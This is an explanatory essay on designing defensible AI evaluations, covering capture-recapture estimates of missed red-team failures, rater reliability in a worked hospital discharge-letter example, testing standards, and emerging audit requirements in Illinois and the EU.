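When two testers work separately, the overlap between their findings helps estimate how many failures both missed. Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to estimate animal populations. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see how many of the next catch already have marks. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) studies the method's use with pairs of people who inspect software for defects.

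Suppose one tester finds 20 failures, another finds 15, and 5 appear on both lists. The second tester found 5 of the first tester's 20, or a quarter. If the second tester also found a quarter of all the failures, the total is

$$\hat N = \frac{20 \times 15}{5} = 60$$

The two lists contain 20 + 15 − 5 = 30 different failures, so if the estimated total of 60 is right, about 30 have not been found. The estimate is rough because it depends on an overlap of only five failures. It would be 100 if the lists shared three failures and about 38 if they shared eight. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimate from 60 to 55, with a standard error of about 14.

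*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists the conditions the method needs: the two sources are independent, people match their records correctly, every case is equally easy to find, and the population doesn't change. Red-teaming will rarely meet the third condition. Suppose a system has 20 easy failures and 80 hard ones, and each of two testers has a 60% chance of finding any easy failure and a 5% chance of finding any hard one. Each tester will find about 16 failures, with about seven in common, nearly all of them easy. The formula then gives a total of about 35 instead of 100, so the testers would think about ten failures were left to find when there were about 75.

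Similar training has the same effect, because it leads testers to the same failures. According to *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, positive dependence between sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. If two testers agreed that one would try fraud and the other weapons, they would find almost none of the same failures and could greatly overestimate how many they had missed.

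*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) tested several versions of the method on documents with 15 to 29 known defects, which software professionals at NASA had inspected. The estimates were generally too low, and no version met the paper's standard for accuracy with fewer than four inspectors. The paper's preferred version, the jackknife estimator, allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its estimates were typically 27% too low with three inspectors and more accurate with four or five. A red team of two should therefore treat 60 as a rough minimum rather than a forecast. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) likewise treats its capture-recapture estimate as a lower bound, and only on what its own sampling methods could have reached.

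### When independent teams test the same product

Usability tests of websites give direct evidence of how much one team misses. Nine organizations independently evaluated Microsoft's Hotmail site and reported 310 problems. Of these, 232 (75%) appeared in only one organization's report, and only two appeared in six or more. In a later exercise, 17 professional teams reported 340 problems with the website of the Hotel Pennsylvania in New York. Only nine appeared in more than half of the reports, while 205 appeared in just one, and 61 of those 205 were serious or critical.

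The Hotmail teams chose their own methods and tasks, but that doesn't fully explain why their findings differed. Even on tasks that most or all of the teams used, about 70% of the findings were each reported by only one team. In *The evaluator effect in usability studies*, Jacobsen, Hertzum and John had four evaluators watch the same videotapes, so the tasks and users were identical. Of the 93 problems found, only 20% were detected by all four evaluators, and 46% were detected by just one.

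Even experienced evaluators seem to miss most of the problems that a group of them finds. *What you get is what you see* (Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen, 2014) studied 19 usability professionals. The nine who analyzed one set of recordings each reported, on average, 33% of the problems the group found. The average rose to 50% for problems that at least one of them considered serious or critical. But they also disagreed about severity. Of the problems that several of them reported, 24% were rated critical by one person and minor by another.

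Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how researchers match the reports. One evaluator may write that a button is hard to find and another that the page is cluttered, and someone has to decide whether these are the same problem. Hornbæk and Frøkjær had 50 novice evaluators and 10 experts match problems from the same tests. Overall agreement was about 40% whoever did the matching, but people fundamentally disagreed about which problems were the same. In the example with 60 estimated failures, a stricter matcher who accepted only three of the five shared findings would raise the estimate to 100.

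AI evaluators should expect similar differences between red teams, though the exact percentages may differ from those for websites. A failure that only one team reports may be serious or may be a false alarm, and trying to reproduce it is a better check than counting how many other teams noticed it. Low overlap undermines any claim that one team has found most of the failures. If the teams had the same instructions, high overlap is weaker evidence that they found most of them. In two usability projects, independent teams that worked closely with the client found the same issues, perhaps partly because the client had directed them to the same parts of the product.

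### The chance of meeting a new kind of failure

A developer deciding whether to release a system may care less about how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered than about how many users will encounter one, since a hundred rare failures can affect fewer people than one common failure. The Good-Turing estimator, a formula from the 1950s, estimates the chance that the next conversation will contain a new kind of failure. It divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of conversations observed. If 12 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 randomly chosen conversations, the estimate is 1.2%.

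Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026), in *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, apply the formula to software to get what they call a conservative upper bound, though it is conservative only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 25 user reports, the estimate was at least as high as the true value in 53% of runs. The estimate also requires a record of how many users encountered each defect, so a red team's list of distinct findings is not enough.

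*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) provides a bound that holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 95%. The bound remains valid even if the developer checks it after every session and stops testing as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit does not, because repeated checking gives the developer many chances to stop when failures have, by chance, been unusually rare.

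Li and colleagues tested their method on real sessions with AI coding agents. They had sorted the failures in these sessions into 538 categories with the help of an AI model. At the start, the chance that a session would show a new kind of failure was about 15%. Establishing that this chance had fallen below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. Using a cheaper automated labeler and checking only some of its labels reduced the number of trusted labels needed from 3,045 to 896, but raised the number of sessions needed to 8,943.

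The result depends on what counts as a new kind. Merging the 538 categories into 20 would make new kinds rarer and let testing stop sooner, without making the agents any safer. The bound also counts every failure equally, whether an agent misnames a file or deletes a company's database. A failure that occurs once in 10 million sessions would almost certainly not appear in 3,045 sessions, however much damage it could do. Li and colleagues acknowledge that no sampling method can put an upper bound on the expected harm from such events if the harm itself has no upper limit. For failures this rare, Kaur advises no longer asking for larger benchmarks and basing any claim of safety on other kinds of evidence.

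## Designing an evaluation whose verdict can be defended

Sampling can answer many ordinary questions about how well a system works, though it can't rule out the rarest failures. To get an answer that another competent team would probably reproduce, evaluators have to make most of their decisions before they see any scores.

Suppose a hospital wants an AI system to draft discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened in the hospital and what treatment should follow. It is considering six systems. Senior doctors will mark each draft out of 20, and the hospital regards an average of 12 as good enough for ward doctors to correct and sign.

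### From a claim to a pilot

The evaluator begins by writing down the claim and who will rely on it. "On discharges like last year's, the system's drafts would average at least 12 from our senior doctors" can be tested because it specifies the tasks, the raters and the threshold, whereas "The system writes good letters" is too vague. If the medical director also wants to pick the best of the six systems, the evaluation has to rank them reliably too. An average of 12 could still include a few letters with dangerous mistakes about medication, so the evaluator needs a separate claim about those mistakes and a separate count of them. If 80 letters contained no dangerous mistakes, the 3/n rule would show only that the rate is probably below about 4%.

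Government evaluators from nine countries and the European Union give similar advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They recommend deciding why the test is needed and exactly what it should measure before choosing any tasks. They also consider it best practice to preregister, which in AI evaluation means writing, reviewing and approving the experiments, and even drafting the report of results, before starting to set up the model.

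Next, the evaluator defines the population of tasks. The hospital has a record of every discharge, so it can draw letters at random from each ward. Most evaluators have no such list. Shavelson and colleagues describe a substitute from mathematics testing. Researchers linked the goals in California's official framework to activities that teachers commonly used, then turned a sample of those activities into test tasks. Someone testing an AI accountant could start from a professional syllabus and a firm's time records. Outsiders can challenge a selection made this way more easily than one made by picking tasks that seem interesting.

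The evaluator then runs a pilot to estimate the variance components. The pilot should be crossed, with several doctors each scoring every system's draft of every letter, because other designs can't separate some of the components. With ten letters, three doctors and six systems, the pilot takes 180 gradings. It will also expose unclear criteria, which the evaluator can fix before the main study.

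The pilot letters shouldn't count toward the final result. The Network calls adjusting a test on the same data used for the final results "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this kind of work. As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the items for adjustments and 20–30% for the final results. That ratio suits automated benchmarks, where items are easy to get, but a hospital with 90 letters would have only about 20 left for its final result. The Network also says that the number of items matters more than the percentage, so using ten letters for the pilot and 80 for the main study seems more sensible.

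### Dividing 80 gradings among tasks and raters

Suppose the pilot produces the same variance components as the earlier invented example, and the hospital can afford 80 gradings per system. In every design in the table, whoever grades a task grades all six systems' work on it.

| Design | Relative coefficient | Absolute standard error (points out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 tasks, one rater for all of them | 0.76 | 1.8 |
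| 40 tasks, the same two raters | 0.82 | 1.4 |
| 20 tasks, the same four raters | 0.81 | 1.3 |
| 10 tasks, the same eight raters | 0.74 | 1.5 |
| 80 tasks, eight raters with ten tasks each | 0.91 | 0.8 |
| 80 tasks, a different rater for each | 0.94 | 0.6 |

With one rater for all 80 tasks, the relative error variance is 12/80 + 1/1 + 8/80 = 1.25. The rater's preference for particular systems contributes 1 of that, and adding tasks can't reduce it. With ten tasks and eight raters, the raters' preferences largely cancel out, but the choice of tasks contributes 12/10 = 1.2 of the total error variance of 1.425.

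Using a different rater for each task reduces both kinds of error. All three components are divided by 80, so the error variance is (12 + 1 + 8)/80, or about 0.26. Few hospitals have 80 senior doctors to spare, but eight are enough to get most of the benefit. If each of the eight grades ten different letters, instead of all eight grading the same ten, the coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.91 with the same amount of grading.

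Spreading the tasks across many raters also protects against a misleading pilot. A pilot with three doctors can give only a rough estimate of how much raters favor particular systems. If the true variance component were 3 instead of 1, the coefficient for 40 tasks and two raters would fall from 0.82 to 0.68. With 80 tasks and a different rater for each, the coefficient would barely change.

The drawback is that each draft gets only one score. If a tired doctor gives 6 to a draft that others would have given 14, nobody will notice. The evaluator can still calculate the standard error from the spread of the 80 scores, but can't tell how much of that spread comes from the letters, the doctors' tastes or careless grading. The evaluator then wouldn't know whether to improve the rubric or add more letters.

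Scoring some of the work twice solves most of this problem. The hospital could use 64 letters and have a second doctor grade 16 of them, which still takes 80 gradings per system. With new raters throughout, the coefficient would be about 0.93. Across the six systems, the hospital would also have 96 pairs of scores for checking agreement.

### Deciding near a threshold

With ten tasks and two raters, the absolute standard error is about 1.9 points. Suppose a system's universe score is 14, two points above the line. If errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that its average falls below 12 is

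$$P\left(Z < \frac{-2}{1.92}\right) \approx 0.15$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. A system two points below the line has the same 15% chance of passing. With eight raters grading ten tasks each, either mistake would happen less than 1% of the time.

The evaluator should decide which mistake is worse and fix the decision rule before the main study. To give a system with a universe score of exactly 12 only a 5% chance of passing, the hospital has to set the pass mark 1.645 standard errors above 12. With ten tasks and two raters, the pass mark becomes 15.2, and a system with a universe score of 14 would pass only 27% of the time. With the eight-rater design, the pass mark is 13.4, and the same system would pass 77% of the time. A more precise test lets the hospital be strict without rejecting as many good systems.

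The rule should also limit retests. A system two points below the original line has a 15% chance of passing one evaluation with ten tasks and two raters, but about a 38% chance of passing at least one of three. The hospital might reasonably want a middle range in which it treats the result as inconclusive and tests 80 more letters. It should set that range in advance, because people are more likely to ask for extra testing when they dislike the first result.

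### Scores and records that others can check

Raters shouldn't know which system produced a draft or what score another rater gave it. Removing the systems' names may not be enough, since a doctor who has used one of them may recognize its headings. The evaluator can test the blinding by asking doctors to guess the system after they have scored each draft. If the blinding worked, doctors guessing among six systems should be right about one time in six. Putting every draft into the same template would help, but it would also remove any real advantage in layout.

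Evaluations often continue for months, and new raters may be stricter than the old ones. The evaluator can measure the difference by including the same anchor responses in every batch. Suppose the spring raters gave 20 anchor letters an average of 12, and the autumn raters give the same letters 10.5. A new system that scores 13 in the autumn would have scored about 14.5 in the spring. If the gap between the two groups varies from letter to letter with a standard deviation of 3 points, this adjustment has a standard error of about 0.7. It also assumes that the autumn raters are equally strict with every system, which may not be true if a new system writes in a style that the anchors don't include.

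Epoch's October and November evaluation results are comparable only if the graders applied the same standard both times. Mixing some of October's work into November's grading would be an easy way to check.

Batches need some raters in common, or shared anchors, and each rater needs an identifier that stays the same from batch to batch. Without identifiers, an analyst has to treat every score as if it came from a different person. In a simulation by Pandita and colleagues with 5,000 ratings, this lowered the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce such a large difference between two models, from 0.045 to 0.019. Many public data sets leave out the identifiers, so readers can't avoid this error.

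The evaluator should also keep the full record of each test. The Network's list includes the model's inputs, outputs, version, settings, and hosting company, along with the machine grader's logs. Each log's label should show whether it came from a trial run or the final test. For human graders, the equivalent record would include every original score, the order of grading, and any changes made after discussion. Someone who suspects the doctors were too lenient could then have others grade the same drafts instead of repeating the whole study.

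### Independent rescoring and the testing standards

The National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) and two other American professional associations have jointly published standards for testing since 1966. The current edition of the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* is from 2014 and is free to read, as NCME's *Testing Standards* explains, and a joint committee is revising it. The *Standards* are written for tests of people, but most of the requirements for judged work apply just as well to AI systems.

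A defensible evaluation must distinguish three checks on a judged score. New raters can score the same work, the same raters can score new work, or new raters can score new work. With the invented components, ten tasks and two raters, the expected correlation between the original and repeat scores is quite different for each check.

| What changes in the repeat | Expected correlation |
|---|---|
| Raters only | 0.85 |
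| Tasks only | 0.74 |
| Raters and tasks | 0.66 |

The first kind, independent rescoring of saved work, is the cheapest because nobody has to run the systems again. It is a good way to catch careless or biased grading. But the 0.85 overstates the reliability of the verdict, and the *Standards* also warn that agreement between raters doesn't guarantee reliable scores.

For pass-or-fail decisions, the *Standards* call for an estimate of how many test takers would get the same result if the test were repeated. With ten tasks and two raters, a system two points above the pass mark has an 85% chance of passing each time. Two evaluations would therefore give it the same result only 0.85² + 0.15², or about 75%, of the time. For a system five points above the pass mark, the results would match about 99% of the time. The *Standards* also ask for the standard error near the pass mark, where results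 are most likely to change when the test is repeated.

The *Standards* also require evidence of reliability for every score that people will interpret, including subscores. Suppose the 80 letters come from eight wards, ten from each, with a different rater for every letter. Two systems' overall averages would have to differ by about 1.4 points for the evaluator to be 95% confident that one was better. On a single ward, the gap would have to be about 4 points, if the components are the same within wards. The hospital could defend a ranking of clearly separated systems, but probably not a claim that one is best for surgery and another for cardiology. Vermont's ratings likewise supported statewide averages but not school scores.

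The *Standards* don't set a minimum coefficient. The familiar target of 0.80 is a convention, and the *Standards* leave the acceptable level to professional judgment. They expect more precision when a decision has serious consequences or is hard to reverse. They also reject bare statements such as "the reliability is 0.90", because readers need to know which raters, tasks and occasions the figure covers. The hospital's report could instead read:

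> System A's drafts averaged 14.1 out of 20 on 80 letters drawn at random from last year's adult discharges. Eight senior doctors each graded ten letters without knowing which system had written them. The standard error was 0.8. We set the pass mark of 13.4 before testing.

This is short enough for a medical director to read, and another hospital could use it to judge whether the result applies to its own patients.

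### What official evaluators publish about human testing

Official guidance on AI testing covers automated benchmarks in much more depth than human judgment. The Network's guide includes machine-graded open-ended questions but leaves out red-teaming, expert assessment, and human uplift studies, which measure how much an AI system helps people do a task. It warns that automated grading can push evaluators toward whatever machines can easily score, and tells them to check machine graders against human judgments. The guide therefore depends on reliable human judgments but has little advice on how to get them.

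In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has taken a similar approach. Its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide to automated tests and says that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, also from NIST, presents a companion report on the statistics of benchmark results. The UK's AI Security Institute has published statistical methods for assessing machine graders and for analyzing evaluations with several layers of data.

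Some guidance does cover evaluations that involve people. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) includes advice on human uplift studies. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes the UK AI Security Institute's method for testing AI as a scientific assistant on tasks longer than the usual short questions. The institute also advises question writers to define correct, partially correct and incorrect answers, so that graders with different ideas of a good answer can apply the same standard.

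NIST (2025) describes an official trial of human testing called ARIA 0.1. Red-teamers and ordinary users talked to chatbots that discussed television shows without spoilers, planned meals, or planned trips. Seven annotators then labeled 508 conversations. The red-teamers also reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether the successes were obvious, so NIST could compare their impressions with the annotators' labels.

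The annotators found it hard to decide whether a chatbot had broken its rules. Before a calibration step, they answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, and couldn't tell 111 times. The calibrated results contain 49 yeses and 218 noes. The share of yeses among definite answers fell from 29% to 18%, a large change for a safety measure. Because the second set is much smaller, the counts alone can't show how much of the change came from calibration.

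The trial's scores also depended heavily on the type of test. One meal planner got a risk score of 6.3 out of 10 from a fixed set of prompts, compared with 3.4 from red-teamers and 2.8 from ordinary users. Its overall score was 6.3, and in all three of NIST's published examples the overall score equals the highest of the three test scores. But the fixed set had only eight prompts, all variations on one request for July 4th hamburgers and hot dogs. Another eight prompts might have produced a very different score. Taking the highest of several uncertain scores also tends to exaggerate the risk. NIST presents these as examples from a pilot and says it still has to develop ways to measure uncertainty.

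### Verdicts with legal weight

Starting in 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced AI models to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of these models and report whether the company has "substantially complied" with the state's AI safety law.

The audit covers the company's compliance and internal controls, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether a model is safe. But the auditor does have to judge whether the company "substantially complied" with the requirement to follow its own published framework for assessing catastrophic risks, and two careful auditors could read the same red-team report and disagree. The audit is therefore itself an open-ended evaluation, usually with a single rater.

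The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* protects auditors' independence better than it protects the consistency of their verdicts. Under its engrossed text, a company can't make payment depend on the result, and the report must describe the methods and carry the lead auditor's signature. A signature makes someone accountable, but it doesn't show that another auditor would have reached the same conclusion. The act also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few exist yet for human-judged AI evaluations. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* calculated that the 2028 start gave the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise, and about a year of that remains.

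Having two firms audit the same company separately would show how much the verdict depends on the auditor. Outsiders may find it hard to check the audits later. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that companies must keep the full reports while they offer a frontier model and for five years afterward, but no state body has an explicit right to see unredacted copies.

The EU's AI Act, which contains Europe's main rules for advanced models, comes with a voluntary code of practice. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, explains that regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary, the code requires companies to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is demonstrably as safe as one already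 assessed or they cannot find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. The code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. For expert grading or red-teaming, rerunning the same prompts would be a weak way to meet that requirement, because the raters and testers would stay the same.

### Cost and discovery

The budget comparison counted only grading, but eighty tasks also take longer to write than ten. Spreading the work over more tasks can still be better when writing time is included. Suppose there are six systems, each task takes ten hours to write, and each grading takes an hour. Ten tasks with eight raters would take 100 + 480 = 580 hours. In almost the same time, an evaluator could write 36 tasks and have each system's work on each task graded once. With nine raters who grade four tasks each, the coefficient would be 0.86 instead of 0.74. The advantage would shrink if tasks took far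 longer to write.

Writing down the pass mark, hiding the systems' names and giving each rater an identifier cost almost nothing and take a few hours at most. The Network says it is still an open question which practices evaluators with little money should prioritize, and these safeguards seem like a good place to start. A small organization may also need only a rough evaluation, for example if the hospital can try a system on one ward, have doctors check every letter and withdraw the system within a week.

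Evaluators can answer the other objection, that fixed plans stifle discovery, by exploring first and confirming later. A red-teamer who has to follow a list of prompts can't pursue a strange reply, but while exploring, testers can change their questions, methods and what they count as failure as often as they like. To confirm a finding, they turn it into a specific claim and test it on new cases under rules they set in advance.

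Suppose a doctor exploring one of the systems notices that it lists the wrong medicines for a patient who changed wards. The hospital should tell the developer at once. To learn how often the mistake happens, the evaluator could sample 80 other patients who changed wards, define what counts as a wrong medicine, and have doctors who don't know about the first case check those patients' drafts.

Exploratory findings need this second step because a tester who makes many comparisons will usually find some difference by chance. If two systems are equally good on each of 20 kinds of letter, and a tester makes an independent comparison on each kind using the usual 5% standard for significance, there is a 64% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference. It is reasonable to look for differences this way, and in practice one that turns up might be real. But the hospital shouldn't choose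 a system because of it until the difference appears again in new letters.
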